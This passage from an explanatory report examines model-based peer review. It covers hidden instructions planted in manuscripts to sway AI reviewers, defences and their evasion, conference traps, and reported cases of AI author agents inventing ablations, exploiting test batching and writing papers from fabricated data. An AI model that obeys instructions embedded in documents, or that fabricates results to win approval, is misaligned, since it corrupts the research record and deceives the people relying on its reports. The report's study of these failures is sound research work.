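|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer detects and scores | 99 | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate detector | 88 | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate detector told it is a reviewer | 97 | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| Reviewer detects and scores, against instructions written to evade it | 24 | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

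The first defence misjudged 42 papers, although it almost restored the average score because scores that were too high partly cancelled out scores that were too low. The instruction still pushed scores up or down even when the reviewer had been alerted to it. Removing the instruction before the review worked much better and requires one extra model call per paper.

The last row is more worrying because an author who knows about a defence can write instructions that evade it. Nine of the 100 papers received a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues did not test the separate detector on these evasive instructions, so its 97% applies only to instructions that weren't designed to fool it. These tests also don't measure false alarms on innocent papers. A paper about hidden instructions has to quote some, and a detector that deleted the quotations would damage the paper.

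Another defence is to have the model read pages as images, which leaves out text that is invisible on the page. However, Collu and colleagues point out that recognising text from images introduces errors and can lose figures and other rich content. Software could instead ignore white text, but an author could then use a very faint colour. Searching for suspicious words is simple but easy to evade. In a small test, disguised instructions still worked 79% of the time, down from 93%. Lin suggests comparing the text extracted from a file with the text recognised in an image of it and flagging any differences. This would catch the misleading font as well as white text, though equations and tables could cause false alarms.

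The wording of the review request can also reduce the effect of hidden instructions. Lin found that they had no effect when he asked the model for negative or critical comments. But always asking for criticism will probably make the filter reject more good papers, as the "critical" persona in the ReviewerToo tests did.

### Conferences that set traps for reviewers

Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch human reviewers who secretly rely on models. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers, described in its *LLM Policy*. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to help understand a paper and polish their reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

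*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), describes the organisers' trap. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling a model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases was almost certainly written by a model that had read the file. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

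They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML required many authors to review in return for having their own papers considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this requirement. The conference rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* policy, reviewers who break the rule can have their own submissions rejected, regardless of merit.

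The true number of violations was probably higher, because the trap mainly catches people who upload the PDF and copy the answer, and a reviewer who knows about it can remove the instruction. But paraphrasing the review alone may not be enough to avoid detection. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the study behind ICML's method, found that over 94% of marked reviews kept their marker after another model paraphrased them. One type of marker, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of model reviews on average.

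Before the ICML deadline, the organisers found that most leading models followed their hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. GPT-5.4, released about two months later, rarely followed a hidden demand for a good review. The tests used different models and methods, but one plausible explanation is that developers have taught models to recognise blatant manipulation, while models still confuse text in a document with instructions and so follow requests that look harmless.

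The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that reviewers objected when NeurIPS set a similar trap in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, said that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. He had converted a paper to Word, seen the hidden text, and recommended rejection because he thought the authors had put it there. He withdrew his objection to the paper after finding similar text in a second one, but he worries that other reviewers may not have realised that the conference had added it. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers for wider problems with peer review.

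The NeurIPS committee replied that it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. It declined to discuss details because that would make the trap less effective. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support". His experience doesn't show whether NeurIPS's version is as reliable as ICML's. The telltale phrases in the NeurIPS version included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write, so its error rate depends on how the organisers combine such clues.

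Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, objects more broadly in argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* that the number of submissions has already made reviewing at these conferences meaningless. He expects reviewers to remove the markers next year. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the trap is easy to evade, but defend it as a way to enforce a promise the reviewers had made, regardless of whether their reviews were any good.

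### Screening papers in a simulated community

A simulated community can rule out white type and misleading fonts by requiring author agents to submit plain text. But if no human reads the papers, author agents have little reason to hide an instruction. They could put it in an ordinary paragraph, where the model reviewer would still read it. The community therefore also needs a separate screen that removes instructions before review. The screen should cover everything that enters the record, since Lin warns that hidden instructions can also distort literature summaries, and later author agents will read accepted papers much as a model does when summarizing literature.

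In the earlier example of 100 good papers among 1,000, a reviewer that was right 70% of the time produced a record in which 21% of the papers were good. If every bad paper carried an instruction that guaranteed acceptance, that share would fall to 7%. A screen that removed 97% of the instructions would bring it back to about 20%. If the author agents learned to evade the screen, so that 30% of the bad papers got in because of their instructions and the reviewer judged the rest as usual, the share would be 13%. The 30% figure is in line with the 30 clearly inflated papers in the evasion test.

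A designer can use the conferences' method to measure the risk by planting a harmless instruction in a few test papers. If the instruction changes the reviews, the reviewer is still following instructions in manuscripts, even if it ignores demands for a high score.

A screen that removes hidden instructions would still miss persuasive framing, which contains no instruction to remove. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording abstracts alone raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by 1.31 points. The same method raised GPT-5.4-mini's ratings by 0.88 points, even though that model never raised a paper to 8 in response to a hidden command.

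## How well do automated reviewers work inside AI-scientist systems?

An AI-scientist system runs a research project and writes the paper, so it is the closest existing equivalent to an author agent. It can produce more papers than its developers have time to read, so they often use a model reviewer to judge them. Some systems also use the reviews to revise their papers.

### How the Automated Reviewer reaches a decision

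The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Yamada and colleagues describe a procedure with these steps:

1. Software extracts the text from the manuscript's PDF.
2. The prompt tells the model that it is reviewing for a prestigious machine-learning venue and gives it the NeurIPS guidelines.
3. The model fills in the usual review form, with comments and scores, and makes a provisional decision.
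4. The model does this five times with the same prompt, so the five reviews differ only through random variation.
5. The same model, now acting as area chair, combines the five reviews and makes the final decision. Its prompt tells it to be "critical and cautious" and to look for consensus.

The reviewer doesn't search the literature, so it judges novelty from what the model learned in training. It also has no access to the code or experiment logs, so it can't check the reported results against them.

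### Validation against human decisions

Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a further set from 2025. As a human baseline, they compared one NeurIPS 2021 committee's decisions with the other's. On the older papers, it had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for the human committee, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Automated Reviewer's F1 score was significantly higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.49.

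F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, can also be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct acceptances, *FP* the number of wrong acceptances and *FN* the number of wrong rejections. The two NeurIPS committees both accepted 99 papers and disagreed on 203, which gives 198/401, or 0.49. The 462 papers that both rejected don't appear in the formula, so F1 gives a reviewer no direct credit for recognising bad papers.

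F1 also tends to rise with the share of papers that the conference had accepted, which was 27% in the NeurIPS sample, 35% in the older ICLR papers and 44% in the 2025 ones. With the same error rates, the Automated Reviewer would have an F1 of about 0.54 on a sample with the NeurIPS share, so more than half of its lead over the human committee comes from the mix of papers. It scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, but accepting every paper would have scored 0.61. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact and that the difference between the two pools could explain the higher F1.

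The reviewers also make opposite kinds of error, despite their similar balanced accuracies. The last column of the table applies each reviewer's error rates to the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 submissions are good.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Good share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 0.49 | 24% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 55% | 0.62 | 17% |
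| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 48% | 0.67 | 15% |
| Single o4-mini review, told to reject when uncertain | 59% | 82% | 0.61 | 27% |

The human committee rejected about half of the papers it should have accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of those it should have rejected. Accepting bad papers is the worse error for a community with few good submissions.

The last row comes from a test of alternative prompts. Telling the reviewer to reject papers when uncertain cut wrong acceptances from 45% to 18% but increased wrong rejections. Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement overall and kept the original prompt, which is reasonable if both kinds of error matter equally. The stricter prompt would probably suit a simulated community better. The margins of error are around ten percentage points, so it is uncertain whether the last row really ranks above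 the human committee.

Some of the older decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data, but ICLR decided on the 2025 papers after the model's knowledge cutoff. Balanced accuracy was 69% on the older papers and 66% on the 2025 papers. That difference is small enough to be chance, so memorised decisions probably explain little of the result.

The task may have been easier because the rejected papers were original submissions, while the accepted ones were final versions, already improved in response to reviews. Yamada and colleagues expect only a slight bias from this. But a filter has to choose among unrevised papers, so testing on the original submissions of both groups would be more informative.

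*The AI Scientist*, the 2024 paper on the system, made another comparison that favoured the model, but it tested the model against a less noisy target than it used for humans. On 500 ICLR 2022 papers, the GPT-4o reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual human reviewers had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. An average is less noisy than a single score, so it is easier to correlate with. If reviewers are interchangeable and any two correlate at 0.14, one of them should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, so the model did no better than a person would have on the same test.

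### Three papers at a human workshop

The validation sets contained only human-written papers, but Yamada and colleagues also closely examined one by the AI Scientist. It proposed a network with one branch for the data's overall structure and another for local detail. The code enlarged the input to the local branch but then used only two of its dimensions, which undid the enlargement. The paper also described a result that was 3.3% worse as a "3.3% improvement". The Automated Reviewer came close to identifying the coding error when it asked for a better explanation of the enlargement step, but the researchers say it only partly captured the paper's shortcomings.

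The researchers then submitted three papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' consent. The AI Scientist wrote the papers without human editing, but people chose them from 37 drafts. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the bar for acceptance, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

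With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the standard of a leading conference, as did the researchers. When they adjusted the prompt to the standard of a workshop, the reviewer passed only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because picking one of the three at random would have given the same result a third of the time.

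The successful paper also had faults that its human reviewers seem to have missed. It credited the wrong people with inventing a well-known type of neural network. It was also unclear about which part of the network its method changed, and one reviewer's summary named the wrong part. When the researchers inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. This overlap makes the reported accuracies unreliable, but reviewers could not have discovered it from the manuscript.

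Other systems have since had papers accepted, usually with more human help. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* mentions Intology's claim that its system, Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference. People verified Zochi's results and corresponded with the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted a paper as a main conference talk after researchers had checked and edited it. These acceptances reflect the work of both the system and its users, so they can't be used to check a model's verdict on unedited output.

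### Higher scores and more invented results

A clearer gap between scores and quality appeared in the system described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), which works more like a new research student. The author agent receives a published paper and its code, looks for limitations, proposes an improvement and experiments until its version beats the original. While writing, it also revises the manuscript in response to model reviews.

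The researchers scored the results with DeepReviewer, a fairly small model trained on structured reviews. Three selected papers averaged 5.75 out of 10. Zochi's public papers averaged 4.50, those from the first AI Scientist 3.30, and three from its second version 2.75. None of the second version's papers scored above 3.25. These are probably its workshop submissions, including the successful one, which human reviewers had rated 6.33. Workshops have lower standards than conferences, which may explain part of the difference.

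The three papers came from a set of 18, six for each starting paper, and the full set had an average score of 5.30. For each starting paper, an author who knew it well compared the six drafts with their code and results and chose the best. In one group, the chosen paper scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. The researchers found more invented numbers and unsupported claims in the higher-scoring papers, so a filter that kept only the highest-scoring paper would have kept one of these.

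Even in the selected papers, the researchers found irrelevant citations, unclear descriptions of methods and conclusions that the figures didn't support. Some papers also described additional experiments that the system had never run. These inventions were mostly in minor analyses, where a reader would be less likely to notice them than in the main results.

The risk report describes how reviews led to some of the fabricated results. When a model reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablations, the author agent would often make some up in the next draft, and the review score would rise. Telling the agent not to invent data was not enough. Giving it a detailed, structured summary of the real results helped more, but some fabrication remained.

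The system also found false improvements that involved no invented numbers. One task was to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The standard test code processed the two kinds in separate batches. The author agent added a step that adjusted each image's result using the other images in its batch, so the method could exploit the grouping. An expert would recognise this as invalid, but the improved result would look genuine in the paper. Miyai and colleagues conclude that reviewers need access to the code and result files as well as the manuscript.

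### What happens when authors aim at the score

A feature indicates quality only if bad papers usually lack it. Once author agents know that the reviewer rewards the feature, they can add it without improving anything else, and it stops distinguishing good papers from bad ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

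Suppose 80% of good papers and 20% of bad papers contain thorough ablations, and the reviewer accepts exactly the papers that have them. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. If 100 of 1,000 papers are good, it accepts 80 good papers and 180 bad ones, so 31% of accepted papers are good. Now suppose the other authors learn from their reviews that their papers lack ablations, and they all invent some. The reviewer accepts all 1,000 papers, and the good share falls to 10%, the same as with no filter. The unchanged reviewer would still have a balanced accuracy of 80% on the original papers.

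If the authors actually ran the ablations, some bad papers would improve, and others would turn out not to work. But the reviewer in the example sees only the manuscript, so it rewards real and invented ablations equally, and inventing them takes far less effort.

Validation studies on old conference papers can't measure this effect, because those papers were written for people. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that such studies can overestimate a model reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt to its answers.

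### Revising rejected papers

The September 2026 study *AppliedScientist* tested whether repeated AI reviews lead to better papers. Its author agent worked on 25 papers that ICLR had rejected and 5 that it had narrowly accepted, all with public code. Over five rounds, the agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript, but it had to keep the paper's central idea. Each revision run took about nine hours, and the whole process cost about $65 per paper.

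The study's reviewer was more thorough than the AI Scientist's. It searched an index of about a million papers, leaving out work too recent for the authors to have known, and assessed each draft without seeing earlier drafts or scores. On 650 ICLR papers, its best version had a rank correlation of 0.57 with average human ratings and agreed with 76.2% of the conference's decisions. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 for their reviewing agents, though the papers and models differed.

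In the main condition, the original human reviews guided the first revision and AI reviews guided the rest. The AI reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best version of each. Starting with an AI review led to nearly the same final score. Papers improved much less when the author agent used a fixed self-review prompt, which suggests that the content of the reviews matters. But the AI reviewer that scored these conditions also supplied guidance in two of them, so its preferences could account for some of the difference.

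The researchers therefore also scored the main condition with Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system whose comments the author agent never saw. Stanford Reviewer's average score rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65 points, compared with 1.16 from the study's own reviewer. This makes it less likely that the agent had only learned to raise one reviewer's scores. But Stanford Reviewer did not score the self-review condition, so its scores can't confirm that outside reviews caused the improvement.

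Using the best version of each paper also exaggerates the gain. If the scores of five equally good versions vary at random around the same average, the highest will be about 1.16 standard deviations above it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the repeated reviews by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing the highest score would add 0.58 points without any improvement in the paper. The correction for Stanford Reviewer could be smaller or larger, depending on how much its scores vary and how the researchers chose the best version. Random variation can't explain the whole gain, because Stanford Reviewer's scores also rose over successive rounds.

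The study treats the agreement between the two reviewers as a sign of real gains in quality. That is plausible, since the agent ran actual experiments, but the independent judge was another AI system and may reward the same features. To test this, human experts would need to compare the original and final versions without knowing which was which, and check the new results against the code.

The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 concerning the idea itself. The reviewer kept most of its objections to novelty through all five rounds. The researchers checked 17 of those that remained at the end, and 14 cited specific earlier work. All 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. A reviewer that checks novelty against the literature may therefore be harder to satisfy with superficial changes than one that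 counts ablations.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

An author agent can deceive a reviewer even without feedback from it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with made-up data. Each paper used one of five strategies or all of them together:

- claiming very large improvements
- choosing comparisons that favoured the new method
- adding elaborate but empty statistics
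- polishing the presentation
- hiding a gap in a proof

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two acceptance thresholds. One made the models accept the same share of papers as the conference. The other was the lowest score for which papers scoring at least that high had an estimated 50% or greater chance of being accepted by humans.

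Acceptance rates for the invented papers, which had no experiments behind them, reached 82.0%. Real submissions would be accepted less often than that under either threshold. The first would admit about 32% of them, the share ICLR accepted. The second could admit at most about 63%, because at least half of the papers above it must be ones ICLR accepted. At the 82.0% acceptance rate, the filter's specificity for the invented papers was only 18%.

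The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues tried asking them to look for fabrication, either during the review or as a separate task. Both approaches helped only slightly, and detection accuracy was barely above chance. A filter that rejected every paper with an integrity concern would therefore reject honest papers almost as often as invented ones.

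The reviewing models are now old, and newer ones may be more suspicious. The study also doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better, since they too would have had no data or code to inspect. On the other hand, the author agent had no information about the reviewers and never revised in response to their comments. An agent in a simulated community would probably have that information and be able to revise.

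### A conference of AI authors and reviewers

The Agents4Science conference, which Stanford University and the company Together AI organised in 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Each paper had to have an AI system as its main author, though people could be co-authors. The organisers' account, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), reports 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 without review and sent the other 253 to three language-model reviewers. Human experts also reviewed 79 of these papers, and the conference accepted 48.

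The reviewers were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each given sample ICLR reviews to learn from. They followed the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines, according to Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities* page. Authors could not reply or revise before the decision, which at least prevented author agents from adjusting their papers to the conference's own reviews.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by AI* reports that about 80 papers passed the models' first cut and that human reviewers then helped the organisers choose among them. This was a sensible use of limited human time, but it makes the models' sensitivity hard to estimate. If the experts mostly saw papers that had passed the first cut, nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected. The conference accepted about 60% of those papers, but that share isn't a clean measure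 of the models' precision either, because the organisers may have had a target for programme size.

People also contributed to many of the accepted papers. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes another AI-scientist system, says that only five of the 48 were fully AI-generated. Denario produced one of the five, using a very limited dataset and a short training run on a laptop. Denario's developers thought this paper would need improvements and a more reliable analysis before they could consider sending it to a journal.

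The conference rejected papers by an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist. The model reviewers praised the papers' technical soundness and thorough ablations but objected to small improvements, modest novelty, missing comparisons with other methods and weak theory. Miyai and colleagues accept all four objections, so the reviewers could recognise incremental work even when it was well presented. The researchers found different problems when they compared the system's later papers with the code, and a reviewer with only the manuscript would have had little chance of finding them.

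Agents4Science did add a check of this sort. Its *Paper Submissions* page lists the results of automated code audits alongside the reviewers' scores. An audit that ran the code could look for test examples that also appear in the training data, as some did in the workshop paper, and for reported experiments with no matching files.

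## What happens when models both write and review over many rounds?

Over many rounds, rejected papers can be resubmitted, and accepted papers can influence what later authors write. A filter's mistakes may therefore add up in ways that a test on a fixed set of papers can't reveal. Researchers have built several simulations that could show such effects, but only some use model reviews to decide what enters the record.

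*AgentReview* (2024) simulates peer review at a conference. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), the agents play authors, reviewers and area chairs, so researchers can change one factor at a time. The process ends with a decision on each paper, and no later author reads the accepted ones.

*ResearchTown* (2024) represents a community as a network of researchers and papers, in which agents read, write and review. It is designed mainly for studying collaboration and the spread of knowledge, not for testing whether reviews keep bad papers out.

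*AgentRxiv* (2025) adds a shared preprint server for author agents. Groups of agents upload their finished papers, which other groups can find by similarity search and build on. The system overview shows no reviewer between upload and retrieval.

Reviews do determine outcomes in two later simulations. In one, models write papers and revise them until they pass review. The other follows thousands of simulated careers over ten years.

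### Papers with predicted results

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had a model reviewer judge human-written and model-written papers for up to six rounds. They took 100 human submissions to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had an author agent write papers from the same keywords. Using two DeepSeek models, the agent searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments and wrote the paper. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted the results and wrote those up.

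DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers using AgentReview's procedure. Three simulated reviewers score the paper, a simulated author replies, the reviewers score it again, and an area chair adds a seventh score. The filter accepts a paper if the seven scores average at least 6. In one published example, the reviewers gave 6, 4 and 5 before the reply and 6, 5 and 5 after it, and the area chair gave 5, for an average of 5.14. The simulated author's reply had mostly promised future work. The reviewer who went from 4 to 5 wrote that the remaining gaps had led to "a reduction in the overall rating", even though that reviewer's score had risen.

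Before the main test, the researchers checked the reviewer on 100 human submissions to ICLR 2025. It agreed with 73.7% of the conference's decisions, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.50. But the rejected papers had human scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9. Leaving out the papers in between made the task easier than filtering papers of all qualities.

The results of the first round were as follows:

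| Author | Average score | Accepted | Scored higher than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.94 | 49% | 26% |
| Author agent | 6.21 | 78% | 66% |

The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points because so many scores were close to the threshold. A small bias can have a large effect on the record when a reviewer's scores are this close together.

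None of the author agent's papers had real results. If they all count as bad, the filter's specificity was 22%, close to the 18% for the invented papers in *BadScientist*.

### Did people prefer the same papers?

Li and colleagues gave human annotators the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper outscored the human one by the most. In these pairs, the model-written papers scored 6.5 on average and the human ones 5.68. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing which paper was model-written. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

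These percentages fit 17 judgments for the human paper, 10 for the model-written one and 3 ties. If the annotators had no preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the human papers were better. It is stronger evidence that people didn't share the reviewer's preference, since the reviewer had favoured the model-written paper in every pair.

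Choosing the largest gaps probably exaggerated the disagreement, because an extreme gap is more likely to include a scoring error. The researchers also removed figures and appendices from the human papers to hide who had written them, which may have made those papers look worse. Of the 13 annotators, six had never reviewed a paper and three were co-authors of the study. A random sample of pairs, judged by experienced reviewers, would give a better estimate of how often the model reviewer ranks papers differently from people.

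### Repeated chances to pass

In later rounds, a DeepSeek model revised rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them. It revised all 22 rejected papers by the author agent and the 35 rejected human papers with available source text. The first revision raised average scores by 0.30 points for the agent's papers and 0.36 for the human ones.

Two of the researchers compared passages from the model-written papers before and after revision and judged that 81 of 174 criticisms had led to an improvement. They had first excluded 56 criticisms that rewriting couldn't address, such as requests for new baselines. An author agent that only predicts results can't properly answer those criticisms, which may be the most important ones for filtering papers.

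By the third round, the filter had accepted every one of the author agent's papers. Repeated chances alone could almost account for this. If a filter has specificity *c* and its verdicts on the same paper are independent, a bad paper gets in within *n* attempts with probability

1 − *c*ⁿ.

A reviewer with a specificity of 22% would pass about 99% of bad papers within three attempts, even if the revisions changed nothing. In the earlier example of 100 good papers among 1,000, even a reviewer that is right 70% of the time would accept 97 of the good papers and 591 of the bad ones if each paper had up to three attempts. The share of accepted papers that are good would fall from 21% to 14%.

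Real verdicts aren't independent, because a model tends to give the same paper the same verdict, so the drop would usually be smaller. A designer can limit it further by allowing only one resubmission or by requiring a higher score on each resubmission.

### Papers that never passed

About 5% of the human papers were still outside the record after five revisions. Li and colleagues argue that the reviewer undervalued these papers and that human experts valued them, but the evidence is thin. The papers had received middling scores of about 5 out of 10 at ICLR, and the researchers mention only one conference acceptance among them. If verdicts were independent and the rejection rate were 51%, about 2% of papers would be rejected six times in a row by chance. Other models also gave the tracked papers low scores, averaging below 6 for every version, so the papers may have been weak.

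The researchers also noticed that low-scoring human papers often dealt with bias, risks, attacks or limitations. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts received lower scores. Model-written papers with more of these words received higher scores, and the tone of their abstracts stayed positive. Li and colleagues suggest that the reviewer gives lower scores to papers on critical topics when they present those topics negatively.

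That would be a serious fault in a simulated research community, because a paper pointing out a mistake in the record is bound to sound negative. But the word list includes "gap", "challenging" and "sparsity", which appear in many papers that criticise nothing. The study also reports that human abstracts with more negative words had a more positive tone, which doesn't fit the explanation. A better test would present the same criticism in negative and positive wording and compare the scores.

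### Is it a preference for model-written text?

*Self-preference* is a model reviewer's tendency to favour text written by itself or by other models. A preference for model-written text in general would matter most in a community with both human and model authors. If models wrote every paper, it would raise all the scores without changing the ranking. A preference for text from the reviewer's own model would still distort the ranking if author agents used different models, because agents that shared the reviewer's model would have an advantage in every round.

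*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes earlier evidence for both forms of bias outside peer review. Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own text higher, and Laurito and colleagues found that models choosing between two options preferred the one a model had presented.

The simulation results look more like the broader form. On three of the ten topics, GPT-4o and a small Gemini 2.5 model also gave the DeepSeek agent's papers higher average scores than the human ones, by 0.18 and 0.35 points. Li and colleagues attribute the preference partly to style, because the model-written papers were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary, and both features correlated with higher scores. But these correlations come from pooling human and model-written papers, so any feature more common in the model-written papers would tend to correlate with their higher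 scores.

A rewriting experiment provides better evidence. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase almost as large as the original gap between human and model-written papers. These papers started below the average for all human papers, so if the researchers chose them for their low scores, some of the increase would have happened on a second review even without the polishing.

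### How paper quality can imitate favouritism

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as model-assisted if the share was above 15%. A person submitted each of these reviews and could change or ignore what the model suggested. The average scores for ICLR 2024 and 2025 were as follows:

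| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave both kinds of paper higher scores, but the increase was apparently 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. The difference stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for subject area.

A reviewer that is lenient only toward weak papers can seem to favour model-assisted papers, even if it treats any two papers of the same quality alike. Suppose it adds half a point to the score of every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of model-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, model-assisted papers gain 0.40 points on average and human papers gain 0.20.

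Two checks support this explanation. The first compared human and model-assisted reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one of each. The extra leniency fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 was not quite statistically significant. The second used one human review of each paper to sort the papers by quality, then compared the remaining reviews. Model-assisted reviews scored the weakest papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but they were not more lenient with the strongest papers. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

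The study doesn't rule out a smaller preference. In a regression within groups of similar quality, reviewers still showed extra leniency toward model-assisted papers of middling quality. Among accepted papers, the estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.39, so the data are still consistent with the original difference. The strongest group in the within-paper comparison included only 29 model-assisted papers.

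### Fully generated reviews

Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4o review papers without human involvement. It scored a sample of ICLR 2025 papers higher than human reviewers did, by 2.25 points for model-assisted papers and 1.62 for human-written ones. Among accepted papers, the two gaps were nearly equal (0.67 and 0.71).

GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, which is enough to explain the pattern. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would score model-assisted papers 2.35 points above the human reviewers' averages in the table and human papers 1.38 points above, so it would appear to favour model-assisted papers by almost a full point.

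The same model was strict when it acted as area chair. Given the human reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 44 of the 107 that ICLR had accepted (41%) and none that ICLR had rejected. A strict area chair may therefore offset lenient reviewers, but in a simulated community it would have to work from model reviews, whose scores fall in a narrow range and whose comments are similar.

Leniency toward weak papers can't fully explain the result in *LLM-REVal*, because it would narrow the gap between weak and good papers without putting the weak ones ahead. For the author agent's papers to score higher, either their writing had to make them seem better or the reviewer had to reward something about them other than quality. The human check is weak evidence against the first possibility.

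The two studies also tested different things. Sharma and colleagues had a large sample and compared reviews of the same paper, but people had done at least some of the work on most of those papers. The simulation's papers came entirely from a model and had invented results, but the only control for quality was the check on 15 selected pairs. To separate style from substance, researchers could have people and models write papers from the same real results and see which papers model reviewers prefer.

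### Ten simulated years of research

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia?*, built a much larger simulation, called SUTO, in which publication affects whether researchers can continue working. They ran 61 separate worlds with over 40,000 simulated researchers and 1.2 million reviews, all using the open model Qwen3-32B. Each simulated year has six phases:

1. Agents that have finished a project choose a new research direction and, in some experiments, collaborators.
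2. They submit papers and cite earlier work.
3. Three model reviewers score each paper from 1 to 5.
4. Each conference ranks its papers by average score and accepts the top share, usually 30%. Accepted papers become available for citation.
5. University researchers apply for grants, and agents that run out of money leave.
6. From the second year on, agents decide whether to abandon, revise or resubmit rejected papers.

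Each agent picks a real computer-science paper from the matching year between 2016 and 2025 and submits it as its own, rather than writing one. This keeps invented results out of the simulation, but the agents can't produce anything new, and Qwen may have seen many of the papers in training.

Reviewers see only a paper's title, abstract and topics, so they can't check a method or find a mistake in a proof. The simulation also has no independent measure of which papers are good. It can show how acceptance rules affect careers and workload, but not the sensitivity or specificity of a filter.

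Accepting a fixed share of papers corrects for general leniency, but not for scores that are bunched together. In the three largest worlds, 62% to 72% of scores fell between 2.0 and 2.5. The prompt had asked reviewers to give more than 60% of papers a score of 2.0–2.5 or lower, so the instructions partly caused this bunching.

### Moving to a distant topic

The simulation has three types of researcher. "Explorers" move to distant topics, "exploiters" continue their existing work, and "cautious explorers" try new topics close to what they know. All three start with the same funding and reputation.

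| Type | Acceptance rate | At least one highly cited paper | Still active in year ten |
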